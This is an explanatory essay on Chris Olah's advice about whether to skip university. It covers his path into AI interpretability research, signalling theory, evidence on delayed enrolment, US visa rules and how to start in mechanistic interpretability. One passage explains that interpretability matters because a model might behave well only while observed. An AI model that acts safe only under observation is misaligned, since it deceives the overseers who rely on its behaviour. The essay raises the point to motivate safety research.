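# Chris Olah's "Do I Need to Go to University?": deciding on, and following, a research path without a degree

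## The essay and the career behind it

"Do I Need to Go to University?" is an essay by Chris Olah, a Canadian machine-learning researcher and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He published it on his personal website on 30 May 2020, while he was leading a research team at OpenAI. Olah has no degree, and about a hundred strangers had emailed him to ask whether they should skip university too. The essay is his general reply to people like them, who are mostly young, tempted to work on something of their own, and unsure whether they need a degree first.

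The reply is more cautious than Olah's own unusual route into research might suggest. He is reluctant to encourage people he has never met to skip university, and he suspects that university would serve many of them well. But he thinks another path is much better for some people, so most of the essay is about how to tell which case is yours. In an August 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said more bluntly that "for almost everyone who emails me, they should go to university." He added that he did not feel qualified to judge for people very unlike himself, such as those who might do better at a trade school. His advice is for would-be researchers and builders.

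### What Olah works on

Olah studies neural networks, programs that engineers train rather than write line by line. The engineers set up a large collection of numbers, run the network on examples, and let a training procedure adjust the numbers a little each time to improve the output. The finished network may translate text or recognise a voice, and the engineers who trained it may still have no idea how.

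Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained neural network. In a companion interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah asks, "What in the wide world is going on inside these systems??" Mechanistic interpretability, the branch he is best known for, tries to recover the algorithms the network has learned. On his website he describes his work as "reverse engineering artificial neural networks into human understandable algorithms".

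Interpretability is one part of AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It matters for safety because a developer who can only watch a model's behaviour has trouble telling a safe model from one that merely behaves well under observation. *Who is Chris Olah?*, a Fortune profile (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), repeats Olah's remark that a real understanding of these systems might let researchers distinguish models that are "actually safe" from those that "just appear safe". He told 80,000 Hours that he also simply wants to understand them, because it seems to him a crazy fact about the world that such systems work and nobody can explain them.

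### Leaving university for a trial

Olah grew up in Toronto. While still at school, he sat in on courses at the University of Toronto without earning credit and had a programming job in a laboratory. He also joined HackLab, a community workshop for people who like to build and take apart technology.

HackLab is also the reason he left. In June 2010, shortly before the G20 summit in Toronto, police arrested Byron Sonne, a security researcher and HackLab member. Sonne had been recording the locations of temporary cameras installed for the summit. When police raided his house, they found a hobby chemistry and electronics laboratory, and an officer thought some of the chemicals were explosives. According to York University's *Tweeting the Evidence in R v Sonne* (2012), police held and questioned Sonne for 14 hours, kept him from a lawyer for nearly 12, and then laid six charges, including possession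 of an explosive substance.

Olah was in his first year of a mathematics degree. He did not know Sonne well; 80,000 Hours call Sonne an "acquaintance" in their episode summary, though the host says "friend" on air. As a student, Olah had a more flexible timetable than most people, so he started going to the bail hearings to take notes and support the family. In what would have been his second year, he took time off to attend the trial full time. He does not name the defendant in the interview, but the trial notes he published online, which are mostly his own work, carry Sonne's name. He also transcribed a police interrogation and posted it so that clicking any line jumped to that point in the video. He thinks this was the most useful thing he did, and that overall he saved the defence a little money at best. On 15 May 2012 the judge acquitted Sonne on all charges. *Guilty of curiosity*, in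 Maclean's, reported that the judge found the prosecution had failed to prove a plan to combine the chemicals into bombs.

The podcast host says in the introduction that Olah dropped out in 2009. That cannot be right, since the summit took place in 2010 and Olah was at university for about a year before he left. He probably left in 2011, which also fits Quiroz-Gutierrez's chronology.

Olah had no research plan when he took leave from university. He left because he was frightened for Sonne, for himself and for his friends, and felt that somebody ought to stand by Sonne, whom others were abandoning. The adults in his life pushed him hard not to leave. Looking back, he calls the decision "altruistic, but not especially effective". He found the research later, so his career is not evidence that leaving university to do research works out.

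### 3D printers and the Thiel Fellowship

The trial left long gaps, sometimes months, which Olah filled with 3D printing. He first designed printers, then worked with a friend on a startup that made open-source design software for printed objects. He also designed a printable vacuum cleaner and worked on printed microscopes. He hoped that a printer able to print most of its own parts would spread cheaply and give everyone access to manufactured goods. He now thinks that the parts a printer could not make were the hard ones, and that the progress was largely an illusion.

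The projects did give him something to show when he applied for the Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel created for young people to pursue their own work outside university. In Singularity Summit's *Olah, Deming & Other Thiel Fellows* (2012), where Olah appeared with three other fellows, the moderator said the fellowship gives people under 20 who leave college $100,000 over two years, with guidance and mentorship. Olah won his in 2012 and found it easy to choose two years of working on whatever he liked over going back to his degree. He told other people that he could still return to university after the two years. The award also changed how the adults around him saw the plan, and he came to value that more than the money.

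Around this time he had dinner with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities at GiveWell. Olah pitched his printing software. Karnofsky told him it did not seem valuable but looked like a great way to develop skills. Olah was annoyed for some years and is now grateful. The conversation contributed only a little to what he did next, but few people of that age get such a frank appraisal of their main project from someone whose job is to compare projects.

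### Into machine learning

About a year into the fellowship, Olah dropped 3D printing for machine learning. His main collaborator on the printing work had left, and he had found a better opportunity in Toronto. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer he knew there, was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar series to rehearse the material. Olah made the switch just before the field began to grow rapidly. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, at the University of Toronto, had trained an image-recognition network that far outperformed its rivals.

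Nielsen then became Olah's mentor. Olah says that Nielsen treated him like a graduate student for six months or a year, and that he matured a great deal as a researcher in that time. This period was the closest thing in his career to research training, and it gave him one of the main features of a good doctorate, close attention to his work from an experienced person.

Olah began writing to laboratories to ask whether he could visit and give talks, though he describes his results at that point as "very modestly interesting". He spent about a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural-network researcher in Montreal who had put out a call for PhD students. Olah visited Bengio's group and received an offer of graduate admission, even though he had not finished a first degree, but he turned it down.

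In making that offer, Bengio's group was willing to judge Olah's skill directly rather than rely on a credential such as a degree. The ordinary academic route was therefore open to him at about the time he joined industry. He was choosing between two strong research groups, which is a different position from that of someone who has no such offer and is choosing between a degree and working alone at home.

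### Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic

Olah gave one of his talks at Google, where Jeff Dean, a senior engineer, offered him an internship at Google Brain, the company's neural-network research group. The group had about 30 people when he arrived, and even the other interns were PhD students considerably older than he was. The internship lasted two years, and at 23 Olah moved into a full research post.

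Olah contributed a little to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and worked on neural networks that generate data, but he spent most of his time trying to understand what happens inside neural networks. He wrote blog posts, made visualisations, and tried many things that failed. He says he was neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, yet for a while he was plausibly the best person in the world at combining the two, and much of his early reputation came from clear pictures of difficult ideas.

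The best-known result of those years is DeepDream, from 2015. Alex Mordvintsev, a colleague at Google, made the initial discovery, and Olah dropped his other projects to join in. The method repeatedly alters an image so that the artificial neurons in a chosen layer of a network respond more strongly. The resulting images, hallucinatory and full of dogs and slugs in psychedelic colours, spread worldwide. They also gave evidence about what the network had learned. When the researchers applied the technique to the category "barbell", they found that the network was responding partly to the arm attached to it. Olah thinks the group did not properly understand its discovery, and compares it to noticing that a warped piece of glass enlarges things before anyone has built a microscope. He and others later refined the idea into feature visualisation, a more reliable tool for examining individual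 parts of a network.

By then he had a definite view of how interpretability research should go, and he wanted to build a group around it that would share its work in progress publicly. He discussed this with his manager and Dean, who were both supportive, and all three agreed that Google was probably not the best place for it. In 2018 he moved to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team, which pursued what its members called the circuits agenda, an attempt to understand neural networks completely by tracing how their neurons connect into working parts. He left in December 2020 with a group of colleagues and helped found Anthropic, where he leads interpretability research.

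Accounts differ on how long Olah worked at Google. He told 80,000 Hours that he was there for "five-something years, maybe six"; the host says four, and Quiroz-Gutierrez says he started as an intern in 2015 and stayed for three. Olah says he had a fellowship in 2012, then spent a year working on printers and some months with Nielsen. This suggests he arrived around 2014, so his figure may be a little high. The order of events is the same in every account.

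### A supported path into a small field

Olah spent much less of this time alone than readers might expect of a standard example of what people can do alone. His self-directed path, the period of learning and research that he planned and paced himself outside a degree programme, lasted perhaps three years, from the trial to Google. Thiel's programme paid for most of it, and Nielsen supervised a good part of the rest. Before that he had HackLab and the laboratory that employed him at school, and afterwards he had Dean and many other experienced researchers. He says repeatedly in the interview that he was lucky in these people. He is probably being partly modest, since he wrote the emails and gave the talks, but a reader who has the drive and lacks the mentors has only part of what he had.

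The other advantage was timing. Olah says the field was much smaller then and growing very fast for its size, which made it easier to get into. He recalls that Matthew Zeiler had done some work on his question but had mostly stopped, that Mordvintsev was doing some, and that very few others were thinking about it. An intern with good drawings and a lot of patience could reach the limit of what was known within months. By 2021, he said, a lot of people were doing many different things under the name of interpretability research.

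## Comparing university with a specific alternative

Olah's essay replaces his correspondents' question, whether they need to go to university, with whether they have something more compelling to do. Whether university is good in general depends on an average over millions of students and every kind of course, so the answer hardly helps one 18-year-old decide whether to enrol. Somebody can be right that lectures are dull and fees are too high, and still have no better alternative.

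The decision requires comparing a particular university course, including its city and price, with a specific plan for the same year, such as a project, an internship or a place in a named research group. A specific plan has a start date and names some of the people involved. Vagueness on either side makes the comparison unfair. Would-be researchers are tempted to compare a real university, including its compulsory modules, with an imaginary year in which every day goes well. Their parents may compare an ideal degree with an idle year.

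Sometimes a student can do both. First-year students have free evenings and long summers, so a project that fits into that time is no reason to turn down a university place.

### Five questions about a year alone

A year of independent work is the hardest alternative to judge because nobody has to approve it before it starts. Olah gives five questions for testing such a plan. Someone eager to start can quickly answer yes to all of them, so each yes should rest on existing evidence.

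The comparison depends partly on whether the alternative includes a project worth spending a year on. "Learn machine learning" is too vague to count, but "reproduce the results of this paper, then find out why the method fails on small networks" might. The evidence for such a project is a page that describes what will exist after twelve months and who would want it, and that somebody who knows the field has criticised.

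The applicant also needs a twelve-month budget for living costs, with the money in hand or firmly promised. A bedroom in a parent's house counts as funding if the parent has agreed.

Olah puts the most weight on whether the person can work unsupervised. He told 80,000 Hours that he steered nearly all his correspondents towards university because doing well elsewhere takes the motivation to work hard "without an external forcing function", which he thinks people often lack. When the host asked whether the path was only for the very talented, Olah guessed that self-motivation mattered more than anything else. His test is whether the person has already completed a large personal project that nobody assigned. Coursework and weekend competitions are weaker evidence because someone else set the deadline.

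The test is good because it relies on what someone has already done instead of a prediction about their character. But Olah formed it partly by watching Thiel Fellows, many of whom the programme probably picked for their projects. He had less chance to see people with equally good projects who left to work alone and didn't succeed. The test is also unfair to a teenager who has spent every free hour in a paid job or looking after younger siblings. That person would learn more from a summer's trial than from risking a whole year.

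The applicant also needs the skills the project requires. Olah notes that many successful Thiel Fellows had nearly covered an undergraduate curriculum before they started, and some had finished a degree before they were 20, so they already knew much of the material they skipped. An applicant can check their own knowledge with little effort by sitting old exam papers from the courses the project depends on. Gaps are fine if the plan includes weeks to fill them.

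The last question is about community and mentors. An applicant can convincingly answer yes by naming specific people, such as an experienced person who has read their work, replied with criticism and agreed to talk again next month, or a group that meets every week and would notice their absence. Planning to find a mentor after starting counts as a no for now. Universities supply classmates and teachers automatically, so applicants can easily forget to plan how they will find them elsewhere.

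### Internships, residencies and startups

A job resolves several of these questions at once. An intern has a salary, a task that someone thinks is worth paying for, and colleagues who will ask how it is going. A residency, a paid training post in a research group, also comes with an explicit promise of teaching. Founders have less security, but a co-founder and a few impatient customers put strong outside pressure on them to make progress.

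The offer is also evidence of the applicant's ability, because an employer who has read their code and wants to pay for more of it has made a judgement that friends and family can't make. This is why getting the offer is usually the hard part, and why the year itself is easier than a year spent working alone.

In exchange, the employer chooses the problem. An internship may also consist of chores, so the applicant should ask who will supervise the work, how often they will meet, and what the last intern did. Working alone may be a reasonable choice for someone with an unusual idea of their own, but probably not for someone who mainly wants to become good at research.

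### Going back

Olah regards a year away as almost always reversible. As far as university rules go, this is roughly right, provided the student does the paperwork. A deferral lets an admitted applicant start a year late, and a leave of absence lets an enrolled student stop and resume. Terms vary by university. Some ask for a reason, some refuse requests for particular courses, and some forbid study elsewhere during the time away.

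Funding can be harder to get back than a university place. A scholarship tied to one year's entry may lapse even if the university holds the place. American students apply for federal aid each year, so a later award can differ. Repayments on federal loans generally begin six months after a student leaves. Anyone planning a year out should get separate written answers about the place and the funding before giving up either.

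People who put off university may not go back, and the simple statistics look alarming. Education Week (2010) reported US government figures in which students who delayed college by one year were half as likely to complete a bachelor's degree. In Texas, about 65% of students who enrolled on time were at a bachelor's-granting institution four years after leaving school, compared with 23% of those who delayed, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Delayed enrollment and college plans*.

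But most of these students were not taking a year out to write software. The Texans who enrolled on time were more likely to come from affluent schools and to have ranked in the top fifth of their year. The US figures don't separate planned gap years from other late starts. *Understanding Graduate Careers* notes that people who take a traditional gap year tend to be better off, to have planned it, and to hold a university place already. The Journalist's Resource adds that, in earlier research, delaying had little effect on completion among high-achieving students from affluent families. The raw difference between students who delay and those who don't therefore reflects both the delay and the reasons for it.

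To separate them, researchers need people who did not choose to wait. Perez-Arce (2013), in *Is A Dream Deferred a Dream Denied?*, found some at a free public college in Mexico City that admitted applicants by lottery. About 40% of the 5,437 new applicants for 2007 could start at once. The rest had to wait a year, after which they could all have a place. Among applicants who had chosen the same course, campus and time of day, only chance decided who waited.

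Perez-Arce surveyed the applicants in late 2008, when everyone had had a chance to enrol. About 80% of those admitted immediately were studying somewhere, compared with 64% of those who had waited. After adjusting for the options they had applied to, he put the difference at 19 percentage points. He estimated that a year's wait kept out about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have started. The effect was larger for applicants from poorer families, and those who earned more while waiting were less likely to return.

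A young person has decades in which to benefit from a degree, so starting a year later barely changes its value, and in a simple economic model nearly everyone should come back. Perez-Arce's explanation for why some don't is that they find well-paid jobs in the meantime, so college would mean giving up more in wages than before. Only 45% of the applicants answered the survey, but he calculates that uneven response could shift the result by only about 3 points.

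Even a few months' delay can make people less likely to go to university. *Disrupted Academic Careers* (de Roux and Riehl, 2020) uses a natural experiment in two regions of Colombia, where a change to the school calendar made thousands of school-leavers wait an extra semester to start college. College enrolment fell by 8% compared with similar schools elsewhere. Only about half of the students affected by the delay began college in the next few years, and the catching up stopped after two years.

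De Roux and Riehl have some evidence on whether students who didn't return would have been better off in college. Seven years later, students from the academically stronger private schools were less likely to have a formal job, and those who had one earned 5% less than expected. Among students from the other schools, which were mostly public, earnings barely changed. So the well-prepared students lost the most by not returning, and they are probably more like Olah's correspondents than the average school-leaver is.

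Neither group had a plan for the time, and a forced wait differs from a year that somebody has chosen and organised. A closer comparison comes from Brigham Young University, where many women interrupt their degrees to serve as missionaries. Marchant and Wikle (2024), in *College Gap Time and Academic Outcomes for Women*, used a change in the church's missionary programme that altered how likely women were to take this time out. According to Church News, 96% of the missionaries returned to college, but they were 10% less likely than their peers to graduate within eight years of starting. Many of those who left did so two or three years after coming back, and Wikle doesn't know why. Most students seem to return after a structured break with a fixed end, but some still don't finish their degrees.

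Olah's claim is best read as saying that the university will usually let you return. But a year away changes what you want, which is sometimes fine. Olah had found something better by the end of his fellowship, so he never went back. Somebody who stays in a tolerable job because the pay is decent, however, may regret it at 30. You can tell these cases apart by deciding before you leave what would be a good enough reason not to return.

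### An invented example

Ruth is a hypothetical 18-year-old with a place to study computer science, and all the figures here are invented. Over ten months she has built a web tool for looking inside a small image-recognition network, and about 40 strangers use it. She has $6,000 saved. If she confirms by 1 March, the university will hold her place for a year, along with a scholarship of $4,000 a year for four years.

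She has three options. She could start university now. She could live at home and work on the tool, tutoring one day a week. Or she could take a six-month internship in another city, at a company that uses neural networks to find faulty machine parts, and spend the following six months on her tool at home.

| | University now | A year alone | Internship, then home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $4,000 scholarship | $6,000 from tutoring | $14,400 in pay |
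| Costs | $16,000 in fees and living costs | $9,000 ($750 a month) | $13,500 ($1,500 a month away, then $750) |
| Balance | −$12,000 | −$3,000 | +$900 |
| Who sees her work | Lecturers and classmates | A researcher who has answered one email | An engineer, every week until March |
| Main weakness | The tool gets only her spare time | Nobody notices if she stops | The company picks the problem for half the year |

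Ruth's parents will pay the university bill whenever she starts, so deferring only postpones the $12,000 cost. The scholarship matters more, because if the university had refused to hold it, deferring would have put $16,000 at risk, and she should probably have started straight away.

As things stand, the internship looks best for Ruth. She passes the personal-project test, so she could perhaps manage a year alone, but she has no mentor and her mathematics is weak. The internship gives her an engineer's attention and lets her keep her savings.

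She starts in September and sets a checkpoint for 1 December. By then the engineer should have reviewed her work at least eight times, and she should be able to name two things she can do that she couldn't do in August. If not, she asks for a different supervisor or leaves at Christmas. If the internship falls through and she works alone, the December test is stricter. A new version of the tool must be in use, and two people who know the field must have criticised it. If she doesn't pass that test, she drops the solo plan, finds ordinary paid work and starts university the next autumn.

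She goes back by default. She confirms the place before 1 March whatever happens, and gives it up only if by August she has a written offer of at least another year's paid research with a named supervisor. A good wage alone isn't enough, because that kind of reason seems to have kept Perez-Arce's applicants away.

Ruth also has some reason to prefer paid work to an empty year. In the United States, students who take more than four years to graduate earn 8 to 15% less a decade later than those who finish on time, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot*. The gap disappears for those who worked full time before graduating. This is a correlation, and employable students may be the ones who find jobs, so it only slightly favours the internship.

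### The same question about a PhD

Olah gives similar advice to people choosing between a PhD and a job in an industry lab. He told 80,000 Hours that, at least in machine learning, they should ask where they can do the best research and how much they would learn from the people around them. People often advise PhD applicants to look closely at the specific group they would join, and Olah advises looking just as closely at a company's research group. A PhD often offers more mentoring and a more suitable environment, but for some people the job does.

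Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reaches much the same conclusion, though he starts out more sceptical. He has no PhD, and joked to 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the most important thing in his career was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD".

Olah gives reasons for and against doing a PhD. A doctoral student can spend years on a narrow topic that no company would fund, and learns to set a research agenda, which is harder to practise where managers set it. But the student gives up four to six years of direct experience in industry and is usually paid poorly. The pressure to publish also discourages people from admitting the limits of their results. Supervision varies greatly, and a bad supervisor can make a student miserable.

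Nanda thinks differences between individual supervisors and managers matter more than the difference between academia and industry. He therefore suggests talking privately to a supervisor's current students, and being wary of choosing the most famous supervisor, since famous supervisors often have the least time. He also sees no reason why the formal end of a PhD should be the best time to leave, and advises students to seriously consider their other options at least every six months.

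This advice seems sensible, though both advisers did well without a doctorate, and people who skipped one and got stuck are less likely to be interviewed. Nanda admits to being biased.

Nanda's career is not an argument for skipping university, because he has an undergraduate degree. Someone who turns down a PhD at 22 has usually had three or four years of teaching, knows some academics who can judge their work, and may be choosing between two kinds of supervised research. An 18-year-old who turns down a first degree usually has none of these advantages, and the alternative is often studying alone at home. Nanda's advice about leaving early doesn't carry over either, because a PhD student who leaves halfway still has a first degree, while an undergraduate who does so may have no formal qualification beyond school. Olah's career is more directly relevant to the 18-year-old's question because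 he skipped both degrees, but it is only one example.

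## What going without a degree costs, and how to reduce it

An employer can't see how good an unknown applicant is, and hiring them to find out is expensive. A degree gives the employer some evidence of the applicant's ability, and would do so even if university taught nothing.

The standard explanation comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't improve their ability, but the stronger workers find it easier. Each unit costs them 0.5 in money, time and tedium, and costs the weaker workers 1. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, only the stronger workers study. A weaker worker who studied would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they get without studying. A stronger worker who studies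 keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. The employer finds that the educated workers are better, so it keeps paying them more. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

The signal works only because less able people find education harder. It can also be wasteful. If the two groups are the same size and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5, and everyone is better off. But if one more able worker stops studying while the others continue, that worker is paid 1. Real degrees also teach things, which Spence allows for.

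### Replacing the credential

Olah suggests offering other evidence, such as publications, open-source software and referrals. Spence's condition is a good way to judge these substitutes. A paper that survives criticism from specialists meets it, because such a paper is hard to produce without the ability it is meant to show. A portfolio of code is weaker evidence than it used to be, since almost anyone can now produce one with AI tools. Code is stronger evidence if strangers use the software, or if the maintainers of a serious project have accepted your changes.

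Referrals address a different problem, which is that a company may never interview people without degrees and so never find out that it was wrong about some of them. Spence notes that an employer's beliefs can drive a group out of a market altogether, after which the employer gets no evidence that might change those beliefs. A referral from someone the company trusts, who has watched you work, can get you an interview anyway.

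Substitutes for a degree may not carry over to a new field, which is easy to miss at 19. In Spence's model, a signal can be informative for some kinds of job and useless for others. Machine-learning researchers valued Olah's illustrations of neural networks, but a hospital or a bank would have had trouble judging them. Recruiters nearly everywhere know roughly what a mathematics degree involves. Someone without a degree who changes fields at 30 may have to build up evidence of their ability almost from nothing, so people with unsettled interests have more reason to get the degree.

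Olah also warns that people probably took him seriously more readily because he is a white man. Spence's model shows how such a gap could last even if employers weren't prejudiced, though real employers may be. If employers judge men and women separately, then, to use invented numbers, men might need 1.1 units of education to earn the higher wage while equally able women need 1.9. After the cost of that education, the able men keep 1.45 and the able women 1.05. Each group's results confirm what employers already expect of it, so employers have no reason to change either threshold. A reader whom strangers tend to doubt will probably need more evidence than Olah did, and a good email may not get them the same response.

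### When a missing degree helps

Olah remarks that lacking a degree can become an advantage later on. The theory of countersignalling, in which people gain standing by omitting a usual signal, supports this idea. *Too Cool for School?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) shows that countersignalling makes sense only when there are at least three levels of ability and some outside information already separates the top from the bottom.

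An earlier version of the paper, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (1998), has a worked example. Job applicants are worth 100, 600 or 900 to an employer, and each kind is equally common. The medium and high applicants have good school grades and can mention them for free. A low applicant would have to lie, at an expected cost of 600. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who always recommends the high applicants, never recommends the low ones, and recommends half of the medium ones. Suppose the employer assumes that only medium applicants bring up their grades. The applicants can then expect the following:

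| Applicant | Mentions grades | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 − 600 = 0 | 100 |
| Medium | 600 | 500 (an even chance of 900 or 100) |
| High | 600 | 900 |

Medium applicants mention their grades because silence is too risky, and high applicants keep quiet because they expect the boss to vouch for them, so the employer's assumption is correct. With these costs, the pattern can hold even if a quarter of low applicants get good references and a quarter of high applicants get bad ones.

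Feltovich and colleagues also tested this on people, using two games that differed only in whether outside information was available. At first, play was almost the same in both games. With practice, the high types countersignalled often in the game with outside information and hardly ever in the other.

Once researchers knew Olah's work, having done it without a degree could make him look more impressive. A school-leaver with no track record who doesn't mention a degree looks like everyone else without one. The advantage comes after the degree has stopped mattering much, so it would be a mistake to skip university for it. Leaving a degree off your website is also different from not having one, because you can quickly add it back.

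### Looking for people who managed it

Olah's advice to look for people who have succeeded in one's field without a degree is worth following. Finding nobody may mean there is a legal barrier, as in medicine, or an informal one that is nearly as strong. If there are several such people, their careers show which employers were flexible about degrees and what evidence persuaded them.

You can't estimate your chances from a list of successes, because people who gave up rarely write about it. Suppose you find ten people who became researchers without degrees. If 50 people tried, one in five succeeded, but if 2,000 tried, only one in 200 did.

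To get closer to the true rate, you could start with a list made before the results were known, such as one year's intake to a fellowship, and look up everyone on it. You would also need to know how similar people did after going to university. It also matters which degree each person lacks. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't the only one at the top labs without credentials, and named Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. But he was sure only that Radford had no PhD, and didn't know whether he had an undergraduate degree. As with Nanda, doing well without a doctorate doesn't show how people do when they skip a first degree.

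### Working in the United States

Talent and good references don't help much when the law requires a degree. Olah calls immigration an "underrated concern" and says that almost all US visas require an undergraduate degree. This is roughly right for ordinary research jobs but too strong as a general claim, since seasonal farm workers and fashion models, for example, don't need one. American citizens can ignore the problem unless they want to work abroad.

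The usual visa for graduate-level jobs is the H-1B, and the employer has to apply for it. NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(h)* reproduces the current rules, which come from an amendment in the Federal Register (2024) that took effect in January 2025. The job must normally require a bachelor's degree in a directly related subject, or the equivalent. The worker must have such a degree, a state licence to practise the occupation, or training and experience that together amount to a degree.

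An applicant needs three years of experience for each missing year of college. A person who never went to university would need twelve years to match a four-year degree. Olah, who had completed about one year, would have needed about nine, and he was 23 when Google gave him a full research post. The experience must include both theory and practice, and the applicant must have gained it while working with people who have a degree or its equivalent in the field. Years of solitary work at home would therefore not count, however good the results. The applicant also needs proof of recognised expertise, such as statements from two authorities in the field or published material by or about them.

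Workers can show equivalence in other ways, including recognised examinations and an assessment by a university official who can grant credit for experience. In May 2026 the immigration service's appeals office dismissed a case in which a professor had applied the three-for-one formula on the worker's behalf. Only the immigration service may use that formula, according to AAO Explorer (2026). Anyone paying for an expert's letter should first ask which permitted method it uses.

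H-1Bs have also become harder to get for people who do have degrees. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026, and the government responded by proposing a charge of $103,265 through the normal rule-making process (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). In September 2026 President Trump extended the original requirement to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The renewal came with further restrictions (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). A degree still makes a foreign applicant eligible, but an employer may hesitate to pay that much to hire a 22-year-old.

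Olah's solution was the O-1, which he describes as "this really weird" visa for people of extraordinary ability. It doesn't require a degree. Applicants without a major award must meet at least three of eight criteria, according to Passright, a company that sells visa services. Caseworks' *O-1A visa for extraordinary ability in 2026* (2026) lists evidence that counts, including awards, press coverage, judging other people's work, original contributions, scholarly articles, a high salary and a critical role in an organisation. If an applicant meets three criteria, the officer must still weigh all the evidence together and decide whether the person really is extraordinary, according to the policy manual of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS, 2025).

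Some changes to O-1 guidance in January 2025 helped people with unusual careers. *Updated Policy Manual Guidance on O-1 Nonimmigrants of Extraordinary Ability* gives new examples of evidence for people in critical and emerging technologies, and confirms that a company the applicant owns may file the petition. Passright adds that podcasts and online publications can count as press coverage if they are about the applicant. Your own blog doesn't count, even if it's popular, but an article about it might.

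Since then officials have become stricter. The law firm SMA Immigration reports that they asked for more evidence in about 19% of O-visa cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and in 24 to 26% in the first half of fiscal 2026. Times of Oman's *US tightens immigration benefit processing rules* (2026) reports that since August 2026 they have been able to reject a poorly documented application without first asking for more evidence. Staying permanently has become harder too. The approval rate for the EB-1A, a green card with a similar test of extraordinary ability, fell from 75% near the end of the Biden presidency to 32% by mid-2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania’s path to US citizenship sees ‘huge decline’* (2026).

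The O-1 is a sensible goal for someone who already has results, but a bad plan for a beginner who hopes to get their first results in California. Anyone who may need one should keep records from the start, including reviews they write, talks, press coverage and the names of senior people who could describe their work in detail. They should be wary of services that promise to build them an extraordinary profile. *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that lawyers are warning applicants about these services.

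### Parents

The people most likely to object to the plan are often the parents who pay for it. An 18-year-old may depend on them for housing, food, health insurance and university fees, so the parents have more power in a disagreement about next year. They can end the experiment by withdrawing support, and both sides may feel that power even if the parents would never use it. Olah advises anyone whose home is abusive to seek specialist help.

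In less serious conflicts, approval from outside the family can help a lot, as the Thiel Fellowship did for Olah. The podcast host suggested that the award substituted for a university credential. Olah partly agreed, but added that unusual plans frighten the people who care about you, who need some sign that you are doing something reasonable.

Olah's $100,000 award gave the adults around him real evidence, because strangers with experience of young people's projects had compared his with many others and chosen to fund it. Most readers won't win that much, but smaller signs of outside support may be enough. A written internship offer, a modest grant or a researcher willing to talk to the family gives parents an opinion to weigh besides their child's. A letter from the university confirming that it will hold the student's place can also help. If the student can't find any outsider to support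 the plan, the parents' doubts may be justified.

### Friends and colleagues

University puts thousands of people of the same age in one place and gives them free time. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this makes friendships and romantic relationships much easier for a young person, and that he had been cut off from many of those opportunities. He called it "a really significant cost that I didn't understand at the time."

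The fellowship replaced only part of this. Many of its activities were in the San Francisco Bay Area, but Olah had no US visa, so he stayed in Canada and visited occasionally. He made some friends that way, and thinks he might have got more out of the community if he could have lived there.

Starting work early didn't solve the problem either. At Google, Olah was in the odd position of supervising PhD students older than he was. A 22-year-old in that position has plenty of company, but it is hard to relax with people whose work you have to assess. They may also have partners and children, and want to spend their free time differently.

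Olah attributes some of the loneliness to missing university and some to the kind of people who leave, who may have had trouble fitting in wherever they went. A handful of life stories isn't enough to tell how much each contributes. For an individual, the best evidence is probably their own past. Somebody who has made close friends through a club or a job can expect to do it again, but loneliness is a bigger risk for somebody whose friends all came from school.

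Either way, a social life deserves as much planning as the research. Sharing a house with students often costs less than living alone, and otherwise only a little more. A weekly club or sports team is better than occasional conferences, because friendships mostly grow from seeing the same people repeatedly. Ruth, the invented student with the internship in another city, could use her December checkpoint to consider whether she has made any friends there. If she hasn't, she has a reason to change something, even if the engineer is delighted with her work.

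## Getting into interpretability and safety research without a degree

Mechanistic interpretability is one of the easier research fields to start alone. Neel Nanda points out that there is plenty of teaching material, and that experiments on small models need little computing power and often produce results within minutes or hours. A beginner can start with a laptop and a rented graphics processor.

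### Learning by doing research

Nanda tells beginners to spend at most a month (about 200 hours) on the basics. He assumes they can already write Python and know roughly what machine learning is. In that month they should get comfortable with linear algebra and write a small transformer (the design behind most current language models) from scratch. They should also learn a few techniques well enough to code them. One is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two slightly different prompts, copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that part of the network affects the answer. ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, covers much of this.

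One of Nanda's exercises shows what the work is like. You get a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feed them to GPT-2 Small, an old and tiny model, and record its activity halfway through the network. Then you subtract the sad average from the happy average and add the difference to that activity while GPT-2 writes. Its output should become more cheerful, and you can have another model rate whether it did.

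Nanda recommends following the basics with two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. Beginners are bad at inventing research ideas, so he tells them to borrow one, perhaps by extending a published paper, and concentrate on running experiments. He suggests they try another approach if they learn nothing in two hours. He also warns that most true results are dull, so they should treat an exciting one as probably a mistake until they have tried hard to disprove it.

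Longer projects start as sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, you drop the project unless it is going very well, and you write up the projects that worked.

A full-time beginner can finish the basics and the throwaway projects in two months, which fits into a summer holiday. Someone with a university place can use that time to find out whether they like the work and keep at it unsupervised before giving anything up. Nanda thinks even a weekend project teaches people more about whether the work suits them than reading papers does.

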